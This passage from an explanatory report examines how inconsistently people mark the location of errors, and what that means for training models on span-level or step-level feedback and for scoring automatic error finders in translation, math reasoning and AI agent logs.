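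Leaving disputed cases out of the training data is riskier when the task is to locate errors, because people disagree most about the cases that contain them. In *ProcessBench* (2024), annotators looked for the first wrong step in solutions to mathematics problems. On the hardest problems, the first three annotators all agreed on 80.1% of the correct solutions but only 47.8% of the faulty ones. Keeping only unanimous cases would discard about a fifth of the correct solutions and more than half of the faulty ones. The remaining training data would contain fewer errors, and mostly obvious ones.

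### Marking or correcting translations

Kreutzer and colleagues tested whether marks could replace corrections. Ten people, most of them translation students, worked on English-to-German machine translations of TED talks. They marked the errors in some sentences and corrected others. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it. The researchers then trained the translation system on about 1,000 marked sentences and about 1,000 corrected ones.

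They also tested whether the location of the marks mattered. In one version, they marked words at random. In another, they gave every word in a sentence the same weight, based on the share of words that the annotator had marked or corrected. The table gives three measures of similarity to reference translations. TER counts the edits needed to reach the reference, so lower is better. Higher is better for BLEU and METEOR.

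| Training signal | TER | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| Corrections | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| One fifth of the corrections | 57.9 | 24.1 | 44.2 |
| Marks | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| Random marks | 58.1 | 24.1 | 43.5 |
| Sentence scores from corrections | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| Sentence scores from marks | 57.6 | 24.5 | 43.8 |

Training on marked errors worked nearly as well as training on corrections. Compared with a fifth of the corrections, which took roughly the same effort as the marks, the marks did better on two measures and equally well on METEOR.

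The evidence that location helped is weaker. Human marks clearly beat random ones, but the random version marked each word with a probability of 0.5, which is more than people marked, so the two versions differed in the number of marks as well as their position. A better comparison is with sentence scores from the same human marks, which discard only the location. Keeping the location improved TER by 0.2, BLEU by 0.1 and METEOR by 0.4.

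Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.201 for marks and 0.542 for corrections. Even when annotators repeated their own work, alpha for marks was only 0.522. These alphas compare the share of words marked or corrected in each sentence, so they don't show whether people chose the same words. Because agreement was higher for corrections, the sentence scores derived from them were a fairly clean overall signal, at least compared with the marks. In this experiment, training on those scores matched training on the marks on TER and BLEU and did slightly better on METEOR, but the marks took much less effort to collect.

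### Labels for parts of an answer

In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a language model on human marks. Fifteen crowd workers who had passed a screening test marked errors in short answers based on encyclopedia passages. They used labels for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, for facts that the passages didn't support, and for missing information.

Two workers marked 300 of the answers. They seldom agreed on exact boundaries, so the researchers turned the marks into labels for predefined sentences and sub-sentences. The workers agreed on whether a sub-sentence contained irrelevant text or a similar error 83% of the time, and on whether a sentence contained a factual error 92% of the time. Neither figure is corrected for chance. In the training data, about 48% of sub-sentences had an error of the first kind. If the rate was similar in the 300 answers, chance would produce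 about 50% agreement, and the 83% would correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.66.

The researchers then trained the language model using a separate reward model for each kind of error. For example, if the second sentence of an answer contained a false statement, the language model received a factual reward of +0.5 after the first sentence and −0.5 after the second. For comparison, the researchers trained another version on the same workers' overall preferences. Each kind of feedback took about six minutes per question to collect.

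The version trained on located errors made fewer factual and relevance errors. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%, and the rest were ties. On overall quality, people preferred it in 61 of 200 comparisons (30.5%) and the other version in 49 (24.5%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The overall preferences were themselves noisy, so these results don't show that noisy locations can beat a clean overall score. Wu and colleagues report that workers agreed less on preferences than on any of the error labels. The reward model trained on preferences predicted people's choices only 57.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The researchers had also removed much of the noise in the locations before training, by moving from free spans to sentences.

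### Labels for reasoning steps

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison for mathematics. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first wrong step. A process reward model trained on these labels then chose among many solutions to each test problem, and the chosen solutions were correct for 78.2% of the problems. On 234 newer exam questions, the figure was 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right.

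The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller, fairer test. They used their best process reward model to label solutions for training smaller reward models, either step by step or only as a whole. Step labels gave better results for every amount of training data. As in the toxicity experiment, one consistent source supplied both kinds of label, so this is good evidence that marking where errors sit helps, but not that it helps when people disagree about where they sit.

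Lightman and colleagues required their human labellers to match the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. This measured each labeller's accuracy, not how often labellers agreed with each other. On a yes-or-no question, two people who were each right 75% of the time, with independent mistakes, would agree only 62.5% of the time.

Newer collections better show how well people agree on steps. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), two experts labelled each step taken by AI agents that use software tools. They agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767, but they could see a language model's suggestions, which may have raised agreement. In *LSR-Ben* (2026), three annotators looked for the first wrong step in scientific and logical reasoning. In 7.9% to 28.0% of cases, depending on the subject, only two of the three agreed. The published figures include no cases in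 which all three differed, so they probably describe the labels after annotators had seen and reconsidered each other's answers.

Agreement also depends on what a step does. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a system that searches for documents before answering. A language model labelled the steps, and a more capable model checked a sample. Kappa between the two models was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning steps, which the models judged by whether they added anything useful. The researchers' own labels for 50 examples matched the first model's 84% of the time.

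### When automatic step labels are wrong in a predictable way

Many developers now obtain step labels without annotators. A common method has a model continue the solution several times from each step, and labels the step as wrong if no continuation reaches the known answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two systematic errors in these labels. A wrong step can be labeled correct because the model corrects itself later, and a correct step can be labeled wrong because the model makes a mistake afterwards.

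*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels with the human labels in *ProcessBench*. On problems the model could usually solve, it tended to locate the first error only roughly, more often too late than too early. *SCAN* therefore used soft labels for the two steps before the marked step. Each soft label was the share of continuations that succeeded, divided by the share of attempts from the start of the problem that succeeded, capped at 1.

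For example, suppose a model solves a problem in 80% of attempts. After step 4, three of its eight continuations succeed, and after step 5 none do. The ordinary method would label step 4 as right and step 5 as wrong. Ding and colleagues' method labels step 4 as 0.47 (0.375 / 0.8), which allows for the possibility that the error started there.

Together with their other changes, this raised the F1 of their process reward model on *ProcessBench* from 19.9 to 59.1, out of 100. When trained on about 197,000 examples, their model did better than one trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels. Location errors are evidently less damaging when developers know whether they tend to fall too early or too late. To learn this about human annotators, developers would need a trusted set of locations to compare with theirs, or at least the annotators' corrections.

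A formal checker can sometimes supply the labels for mathematical proofs. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, to label steps for training a model that reads proofs in ordinary language. This avoids disagreement between annotators, but it wouldn't help with a leaflet or an essay.

### Training on spans that people hardly agreed on

The most direct test of noisy human spans is *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025). Annotators read two long answers from a language model, highlighted what they liked and disliked, gave reasons, and chose the better answer. This took only 9% longer than choosing without highlighting. On 100 items that all four annotators judged, Fleiss's kappa was 0.47 for the overall choice, but agreement on exact spans was negligible.

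The language model then rewrote each answer, using one annotator's comments to fix one disliked span at a time. The researchers paired each rewrite with the version before it and trained the model to prefer the rewrite. They also compared several ways of making such pairs, and people judged the results. The ratings below are Elo scores, as in chess.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo score |
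|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1383 |
| The annotators' overall choices | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and first fix | 277 | 1525 |
| Original answer and complete rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| Each fix, reduced to a sample | 277 | 1620 |
| Each fix | 1,303 | 1634 |

The best version leads the one trained on overall choices by 169 points, so people would be expected to prefer the best version's answers about 73% of the time. The 95% interval for the lead is wide, from 4 to 247 points, which corresponds to preference rates from 51% to 81%.

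Here, training on marked spans worked better than training on overall judgments, even though annotators were very inconsistent in the spans they marked and moderately consistent in their overall judgments. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the low agreement doesn't mean people rejected each other's marks, because nobody had asked them to mark everything. The training method also made their differences less harmful. The model could edit beyond the edges of a span, so exact boundaries mattered little. An error that an annotator missed usually appeared in both versions of a pair, so it didn't favor either one. Under Kreutzer and colleagues' scheme, training would have rewarded the missed error.

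However, the annotators' reasons and the rewrites supplied much more information than location alone. Complete rewrites scored nearly as well as rewrites split into separate fixes. The spans may have been useful mainly because they helped the model write a better answer. Training the model on rewrites of its answers that it produced without any feedback would show how much the annotators contributed.

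### Training on spans that a machine marked

Human marks are expensive, so some researchers use automatic ones. Ramos, Almeida and colleagues trained translation systems on errors marked by xCOMET in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2024). In Thellmann and colleagues' comparison, a larger version of xCOMET reached a character F1 of only 0.26 with professional annotators, so the locations it marks are far from reliable by human standards.

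One set of systems received a reward for each word, based on whether xCOMET had marked it as an error and how severe the error was. Another set received a single xCOMET score for each translation. Two professional translators rated the two methods similarly on fairly short texts. On a newer collection with longer texts, the systems trained with word-level rewards scored 2.3 points higher out of 100, and their advantage was larger for long inputs, as expected if an overall score makes it harder to find the error in a longer text.

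The size of the penalties mattered as much as their location. For English-to-French translation, an automatic quality score was 86.01 before this stage of training. Word-level rewards raised it to 87.17 when a correct word earned 8 points and a minor, major or critical error earned 4, 2 or 1. With MQM-style weights of 0, −1, −5 and −25 for the same four categories, the score was 85.97, no better than before.

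*Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of penalising unfaithful words in summaries, using words marked by the language model GPT-4o. Gradient ascent lowers the log of a marked word's probability, as Kreutzer and colleagues' negative weights do. It worked only when marked words had about 1% of the weight. With more, the models could stop producing coherent text. Unlikelihood training, which raises the log of (1 − probability), still worked when marked words had 70% of the weight.

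The formulas suggest why. If a marked word already has a probability of 0.01, reducing it to 0.001 improves the gradient ascent objective by 2.3, and each further tenfold reduction improves it by the same amount. Under unlikelihood training, the first reduction improves the objective by only 0.009, and further reductions improve it by even less. A false mark can therefore do much more damage under gradient ascent.

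Both methods did better than training on faithful summaries alone, but that baseline had no negative examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of marking where the errors are. A third method, which subtracted the effect of training on unfaithful summaries, did about as well as unlikelihood training, even though its published formula doesn't use the marked words. Huang and colleagues also don't establish how reliable GPT-4o's marks were, and one of their main measures of success was a score from GPT-4o.

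### Noisy locations against clean overall scores

The table compares the experiments that included some kind of overall signal.

| Experiment | More consistent signal | Did location help? |
|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues, against scores from corrections | Overall scores | No |
| Wu and colleagues, on answers | Error labels | Yes for specific errors, unclear overall |
| Lightman and colleagues, smaller test | Same model for both | Yes |
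| CH-Wang and colleagues | Overall choices | Yes, combined with reasons and rewrites |
| Ramos and colleagues | Same model for both | Yes on longer texts |

Only two experiments, one by Kreutzer and colleagues and one by CH-Wang and colleagues, compared the error locations people marked with a more consistent overall judgment, and their results conflict. Text length may be part of the reason, since locating an error helps less in a single sentence than in an answer of several paragraphs. The rewrites may matter more, because they turned the marks into a different kind of signal.

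None of these experiments varied the amount of disagreement while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could do this by moving a growing share of one set of human marks to random places in the same text, without changing the marks' number or length. Training a system on each version would show how inaccurate the locations can become before training on an overall score works better. To imitate systematic disagreement, researchers could move every mark in the same direction or remove all the marks on one kind of error.

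## Using human marks to check AI output and automatic error finders

Human marks can be used to test AI systems as well as train them. Researchers use a person's marks as an answer key and score an automatic error finder by how well its marks match. Developers also ask people to read long AI output and mark where it went wrong. People miss errors in both tasks, so even a perfect error finder would score poorly against some answer keys.

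### Ten errors and an incomplete answer key

Suppose a text contains ten errors, each with one clear location. Ines and Paul independently find six each, and neither marks correct text. Paul has a 60% chance of finding any error that Ines found, so on average they share 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 marks. If Paul's marks are scored against Ines's, precision and recall are both 3.6/6, so F1 is 0.60.

Suppose an automatic finder marks all ten errors and nothing else, and is scored against Ines's marks. Its recall is 1, but its precision is only 6/10 and its F1 is 0.75, because the four errors she missed count as false positives.

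A finder's score can therefore be higher than the agreement between people. If each person finds a share *p* of the errors, their F1 with each other is *p*, while a perfect finder scores 2*p* / (1 + *p*) against one person's marks. The perfect finder's score is higher unless *p* is 1. The QWK of an ideal essay grader followed the same formula.

Other finders could get similar scores for quite different reasons. Paul's row gives averages.

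| What the finder marks | Precision | Recall | F1 against Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul's six errors | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| All ten errors | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Ines's six errors and four harmless phrases | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| All ten errors and five harmless phrases | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Ines's six errors only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A score above 0.60 shows that the finder's marks resemble Ines's more closely than Paul's do. It doesn't show that the finder is more accurate than Paul, since a finder with four false marks out of ten can score the same as a perfect one. The finder that scores highest repeats all of Ines's oversights, as a system trained on her earlier marks might. A score below 0.60 also doesn't show that a finder misses more errors than Paul does, since the one that scores 0.57 misses none.

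Precision and recall are more informative separately. Ines found 60% of the errors, so a finder that makes no false marks will have an average precision of 0.60, the same as Paul's, however many errors it finds. A much lower precision suggests false marks, but it could also mean that the finder marks real errors that both people ignore. If Ines and Paul ignored the same four errors of style, for example, they would agree perfectly, and a perfect finder would still have a precision of only 0.75.

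Combining Ines's and Paul's marks makes a better answer key, because together they find 8.4 of the ten errors on average. Against this key, a perfect finder would score about 0.91, and a third annotator who found six errors would score about 0.70. Real annotators also make false marks, which someone would have to remove before using the combined key.

### The WMT25 error-detection task

WMT runs a yearly competition for automatic error finders. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report the results for 16 language pairs in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. Each finder marked error spans and labelled them minor or major. The organisers scored the marks by character F1, with half credit for a character that had the wrong severity. For the 14 language pairs that people annotated under ESA, the organisers also scored a second set of human marks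 as if it were another entry.

Almaghout and colleagues cite these results as 9–13% for the best automatic systems and 47% for people. The first range is right, since the three main entries averaged 9.1%, 11.6% and 13.5%. The 47% is too high, since the 14 published scores for the second set of human marks average 40.0%. Adding a score of 100% for each of the two language pairs that had no second set, then dividing the total by 16, gives exactly the published average of 47.48%. The published averages for human precision and recall contain the same mistake.

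Even the 40% figure depends heavily on four language pairs. Many of the translations into Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri and Serbian were in the wrong language, dialect or script, and annotators often marked whole segments of the translations into Maasai. Marking whole segments inflates agreement, and agreement between people reached 93.4% for Maasai. The table gives averages recalculated from the published scores, with and without these four pairs.

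| Marks compared with the first human set | 14 language pairs | Without the four pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Second human set | 40.0% | 27.1% |
| GemSpanEval | 13.0% | 10.1% |
| AIP | 11.7% | 11.1% |
| AutoLQA | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| XCOMET-XXL (baseline) | 11.9% | 11.0% |

People still agreed with each other more than twice as closely as any finder agreed with them. Random oversights in the answer key can't explain this gap, because they would lower a second annotator's score at least as much as a perfect finder's. GemSpanEval, a version of Google's Gemma model trained on earlier MQM marks, had an average precision of about 29% and a recall of about 10% on the 14 pairs. The second human set had about 40% for both. AIP, which used OpenAI's reasoning models, found more of the marked text but had a precision of only about 10% across all 16 pairs, although its prompt asked only for errors it was confident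 about.

The averages also include two language pairs on which people hardly agreed. For English to Japanese, human agreement was 12.0% and AIP scored 10.1%. For English to Chinese, the figures were 12.3% and 8.9%. AIP came close to human agreement on these pairs mainly because human agreement was so low.

### The WMT26 task

WMT (2026) set the task again, for 21 language pairs, with human marks from a version of ESA called cESA. It also added a simpler task, in which systems only decide whether each segment is free of errors. The organisers score these decisions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, a correlation between two sets of yes-or-no labels. Unlike F1 for marked errors, this gives credit for correctly judging a segment free of errors.

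The human marks are now public, but WMT doesn't seem to have published a ranking of the 2026 error finders as of early December 2026. *In the Blind* (2026), which analyses the data, reports that annotators marked 561,481 error spans in output from 48 systems. Only 19.2% of the translated segments had more than one set of annotations. For the rest, the answer key depends on a single set, so nobody can measure human agreement on it.

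*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) describes one of the entries, which uses a language model to check accuracy, fluency and consistency separately. Kim and colleagues wrote before the human marks came out, so they could only examine the system's output. FACET gave the best mean rank, 1.3, to machine translations that people had corrected, and a much lower one, 13.3, to translations that people had written from scratch. Kim and colleagues suggest that it may reward polished writing or be biased towards translations that stay close to the original's structure, but they acknowledge that only human judgments can settle this.

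Scoring FACET's marks will also require deciding which locations count as correct. If a translation uses two names for the same place, FACET marks every use of the name that fits the document less well. If an annotator marked that name only once, FACET's other marks would count as false, even though both had found the same problem.

### When a finder scores above experts

Newer finders have done better than those in the 2025 competition. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had three professional linguists independently mark errors in each of 600 English-to-Russian translations. They used two linguists' marks as separate answer keys and scored the third linguist and the automatic finders against each key in the same way. Two marks counted as a match if they shared at least one character. Their best finder, ORBIT-MC, combines reports from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini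 3.1 Pro.

| Marks compared with the experts' | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 44.3% | 46.8% | 45.5% |
| ORBIT-MC | 45.8% | 60.3% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 46.2% | 51.5% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 alone | 17.4% | 41.8% | 24.6% |
| WMT's own annotators | 61.9% | 12.3% | 20.6% |

ORBIT-MC had about the same precision as an expert and much higher recall. In the ten-error example, a finder that caught more errors than Paul without making false marks would show the same pattern. DeepSeek-V3.2 made more than twice as many marks as an expert, but its low precision suggests that many were false.

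However, the finders' marks tended to be longer than the experts', so they were more likely to overlap with another mark by chance. When Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues gave partial credit based on how much two marks overlapped, precision fell by 5.7 points for the third expert and by 14.3 to 19.5 points for the three models working alone. The expert's F1 was then about 40%, and the models' were between about 35% and 40%. These finders are therefore at least competitive with an expert at noticing where something is wrong, but worse at marking the exact words.

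The choice of human marks to score against mattered as much as the matching rule. On WMT's 2023 MQM marks, ORBIT-MC scored above a second annotator for both English to German (39.7% against 35.7%) and Chinese to English (49.9% against 42.9%). On the 2025 ESA marks for English to Italian, it scored below a second annotator (18.2% against 22.6%), with a recall of 70.1% and a precision of 10.5%. The researchers attribute the low precision to ESA annotators marking few errors. This is plausible, but the scores alone don't show how many of the extra marks were on real errors that the annotators had left unmarked.

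Some studies have no measure of human agreement to compare with the model's score. Thellmann and colleagues found a character F1 of 0.48 for GPT-5.2, but they had only one annotator for each of their nine languages, so a second professional might have scored higher or lower than the model. Under their span-matching rule, GPT-5.2's F1 ranged from 0.34 to 0.78 between languages. The model may have been better at some languages, but some annotators may also have been more thorough. With only 25 segments per language, some of the variation may also be due to chance.

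Even if an automatic error finder clearly exceeds the level of agreement between people, that may not justify replacing them. Almaghout and colleagues warn against concluding that it does when the people themselves are unreliable. If two annotators agree at an F1 of 0.12, a finder that reaches 0.15 with one of them has exceeded a very low standard.

### Where an AI agent went wrong

An AI agent works through a task in steps, such as searching the web, running a program or sending a message to another agent. A log records each step. If the final answer is wrong, the developer needs to know which step to fix. Researchers call the search for that step failure attribution.

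According to *DoVer* (2025), a common approach is to find the earliest decisive error, meaning the first step where acting correctly would have led the agent to success. This resembles the definition of location for a text, since both depend on what would have to change. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, so if a later agent was responsible for catching a mistake and didn't, they blame the later agent.

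Suppose a team of agents writes the leaflet about the bridge, and the parish records list Anna Holm's death in 1930. At step 3, a search agent copies the year as 1934. At step 5, a checking agent, whose job is to compare dates with the records, approves it. At step 8, a writing agent puts it in the leaflet. The decisive error is at step 3 under the common definition and at step 5 under Chen and colleagues' rule. Two reviewers who both understand what happened could still name different steps and agents.

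Agreement between reviewers means little unless they share a definition and work separately. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, an early collection of logs of failed tasks. Three experts divided the logs among themselves, and each noted which of their own labels were uncertain. All three then discussed those cases until they agreed. Because the experts had not labelled the same logs independently, the procedure can't show how often they would have agreed.

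Chen and colleagues measured agreement among experts working independently on 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for which agent was responsible and 0.64 for the exact step. By the usual thresholds, the first figure supports tentative conclusions and the second falls slightly short, although both are high compared with the alphas for marked words in most translation studies. The experts' task was easier because the runs were already divided into steps, and the experts knew that each run had failed and had to choose only one step.

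Neither figure shows how often reviewers chose nearby steps. Agreement on the agent doesn't show this either, because the same agent may act many times, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out. Two reviewers who choose steps 4 and 40 agree on the agent if it acted at both, while reviewers who choose steps 4 and 5 may disagree on the agent. A study could count choices within two steps of each other as a match, but it would have to allow for chance agreement. In a log of 40 steps, two people choosing at random would pick the same step 2.5% of the time and be within two steps of each other about 12% of the time.

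These collections rarely measure human agreement on whether a run failed, because researchers can usually compare the final answer with a known one. *ProcessBench* comes closer, since its annotators also had to identify solutions with no errors. They agreed much less often on faulty solutions than on correct ones. But to agree on a faulty solution, they had to choose the same first wrong step, so the difference reflects disagreement about where the error was as well as whether there was one.

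Reviewers may also disagree because the log leaves out information they need. The 184 Who&When logs record what the agents produced but not the instructions and messages they received, and Chen and colleagues judged that developers couldn't reliably locate the failure in at least 21% of them. Missing information also affected automatic methods. One method named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30% with complete logs, but only 54% and 17% without the agents' inputs and the description of the system.

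Some runs have no single decisive step. *DoVer* describes logs in which an agent system tries one approach, fails, and starts again with another, so each attempt can contain its own decisive error. In one of these attempts, a coordinating agent gave an invalid instruction and the agent that received it then did something unrelated. A reviewer who can name only one step must leave out part of the explanation.

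*ReCast* (2026) used three language models instead of people for the first round of labelling, on 1,496 failed runs.

| Agreement on the step that caused the failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All valid answers the same | 766 | 51.2% |
| Two of three the same | 346 | 23.1% |
| Sent to people for review | 384 | 25.7% |

People reviewed only the runs on which the three models hadn't reached a majority, which saved them from reviewing about three quarters of the runs. But nobody would notice if all three models made the same mistake. Reviewing a random sample of the runs on which all three agreed would show how often this happens.

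### Finding an error and confirming one

Confirming a reported error is usually easier than finding one, because the reviewer only has to check a particular claim about a particular place instead of searching the whole text, including the parts that look fine. But checking a list of reported errors can't reveal any that the list leaves out.

Suppose a language model writes a critique of the ten-error text that flags five real errors and three harmless phrases. If Paul only checks the critique, and does so perfectly, he confirms five errors and rejects three claims. Working alone, he would have found six errors. If he searches first and then reads the critique, he will already have found, on average, three of the five real errors it flags. The critique then adds two, and he finishes with eight.

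Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues had expert linguists mark errors in another 600 translations. One group first worked without ORBIT-MC's reports, then read them and revised their marks. Another group had the reports from the start.

| Marks | Errors per segment | Major errors per segment |
|---|---|---|
| First group, working alone | 5.60 | 1.00 |
| First group, after reading the reports | 7.04 | 1.11 |
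| Second group, with the reports from the start | 6.00 | 1.03 |
| ORBIT-MC's reports | 8.09 | 0.78 |

The reports led the first group to add 1.44 marks per segment overall, but only 0.11 of these were major. The experts may have recognised small errors they had missed, or they may have marked things they would normally accept because of the reports. The researchers didn't measure whether the marks became more accurate. The second group made fewer marks than the first group's final total, which might mean searching first is better, but the groups were different people.

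The *METC* study and the experiment with planted marks suggested that a reviewer's approval of a mark is also weak evidence that they would have made it on their own.

Models asked to check their own lists of errors find more errors but also add more marks that are doubtful. When Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to add anything missing from its first list, recall rose from 51.5% to 58.4% and precision fell from 46.2% to 40.5%.

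Agent logs sometimes allow better confirmation of an error, because a developer can change the suspect step and run the system again. Chen and colleagues added this check to an automatic method, and its accuracy in finding the exact step with the error rose from 30.3% to 33.3%. The gain is small, perhaps because rerunning can only test steps the method has already flagged.

### Estimating what both reviewers missed

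If two reviewers search independently, the overlap between their marks can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in much the same way, by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many they caught both times.

Paul found 3.6 of Ines's six errors, or 60%. If he was equally likely to find the errors she missed, his six marks should be 60% of all the errors in the text. In general,

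total errors ≈ (Ines's marks × Paul's marks) / shared marks = 6 × 6 / 3.6 = 10

Together they found 6 + 6 − 3.6 = 8.4 errors, so the estimate is that both missed 1.6.

The figure of 3.6 shared marks is an average, since two people can share only a whole number of marks. If each finds exactly six of the ten errors at random, the possible results are as follows.

| Shared marks | Probability | Estimated total |
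|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 18 |
| 3 | 38% | 12 |
| 4 | 43% | 9 |
| 5 | 11% | 7.2 |
| 6 | 0.5% | 6 |

An estimate from one short text is therefore unreliable even if all the assumptions hold. Adding up the marks from many texts before calculating reduces this problem, but it doesn't help if the assumptions are wrong. In each case below, the text really has ten errors.

| Situation | Marks each | Shared | Estimated total |
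|---|---|---|---|
| All errors equally easy to find | 6 | 3.6 | 10 |
| Five obvious errors and five subtle ones | 6 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Both reviewers only confirm the same five suggestions | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One shared error marked in two different places | 6 | 2.6 | 13.8 |
| Each reviewer also makes four false marks | 10 | 3.6 | 27.8 |

In the second row, both reviewers always find the obvious errors, and each has a one-in-five chance of finding any given subtle one. Their F1 is 0.87 and the formula gives an estimate of almost no missed errors, but on average there are 3.2 errors that neither reviewer finds. This is the most dangerous case because high agreement makes the review look complete.

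Some errors are easier to find than others. In the English-to-Russian data, 61.9% of the marks made by WMT's annotators matched an expert's, compared with 44.3% of the marks made by another expert. WMT's annotators marked far fewer errors, presumably mostly the obvious ones.

The same data show how the estimate can be much too high. The experts made about 5.3 marks per segment and agreed at an F1 of 0.455, so the formula gives 5.3 / 0.455, or nearly 12 errors per segment. The original English segments averaged 377 characters, or roughly 60 words, so this would mean about one error every five words, which is hard to believe of translations the researchers describe as good enough to publish. Many of the unmatched marks were probably matters of taste, which the formula treats as errors that the other expert overlooked.

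Restricting the estimate to serious errors should help, because people disagree less about whether these are errors. The third expert marked 65.3% of the errors that another expert had called major or critical. If each expert independently misses about 35% of such errors, two experts will both miss about 12% (0.35 × 0.35). The real figure is probably higher, because some serious errors are hard for everyone to see.

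The formula also needs a count of one-to-one matches. In the RATE study by Popov and colleagues, professionals covered 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators marked, and WMT's annotators covered 21% of the errors that the professionals marked. The first share implies 0.59 matches per segment and the second implies 0.98. The second figure can't be a count of one-to-one matches, because WMT's annotators made only 0.65 marks per segment. Anyone who wants to estimate missed errors should match the marks in pairs and publish the totals.

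### What a reviewer should record

A reviewer's report is more useful if it states separately whether there is an error, roughly where it is, which words are wrong, and how sure the reviewer is. Two people should review a sample of the texts independently so that their agreement on each of these points can be measured separately. Ines's report on the dates in the leaflet might look like this.

| Part of the report | Ines's entry | How to measure agreement |
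|---|---|---|
| Presence | The text contains an error | Kappa on "error" and "no error", with F1 for each label |
| Rough location | The first two sentences conflict | Kappa on sentences, or the share of choices within two steps of each other in a log, compared with chance |
| Exact span | "1932", linked to "1934" | Character F1 and any-overlap F1 |
| Confidence | 95% that the dates conflict, 50% that "1932" is the wrong one | The share of entries at each level of confidence that a second reviewer also made |

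Agreement on whether an error is present should be reported separately from agreement on where it is, because people can disagree even about very bad output. Lavie and colleagues tested how well a second annotator could identify translations that the first had scored below 10 out of 100. F1 was 98% for Egyptian Arabic, 46% for Icelandic and 13% for Russian, so a developer who knew only the average would trust the Russian reports far too much.

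The report should also say whether the reviewer found the error before or after seeing a suggestion, since only errors found independently can be used to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. For an agent log, it should say which definition of a decisive step the reviewer used.

Ines needs two confidence figures because she can be sure that something is wrong without knowing which words to change. If she gave a single figure of 50%, the leaflet's editor might ignore a contradiction that is almost certainly there, and if she gave 95%, the editor might change "1932", which the parish records show is correct.
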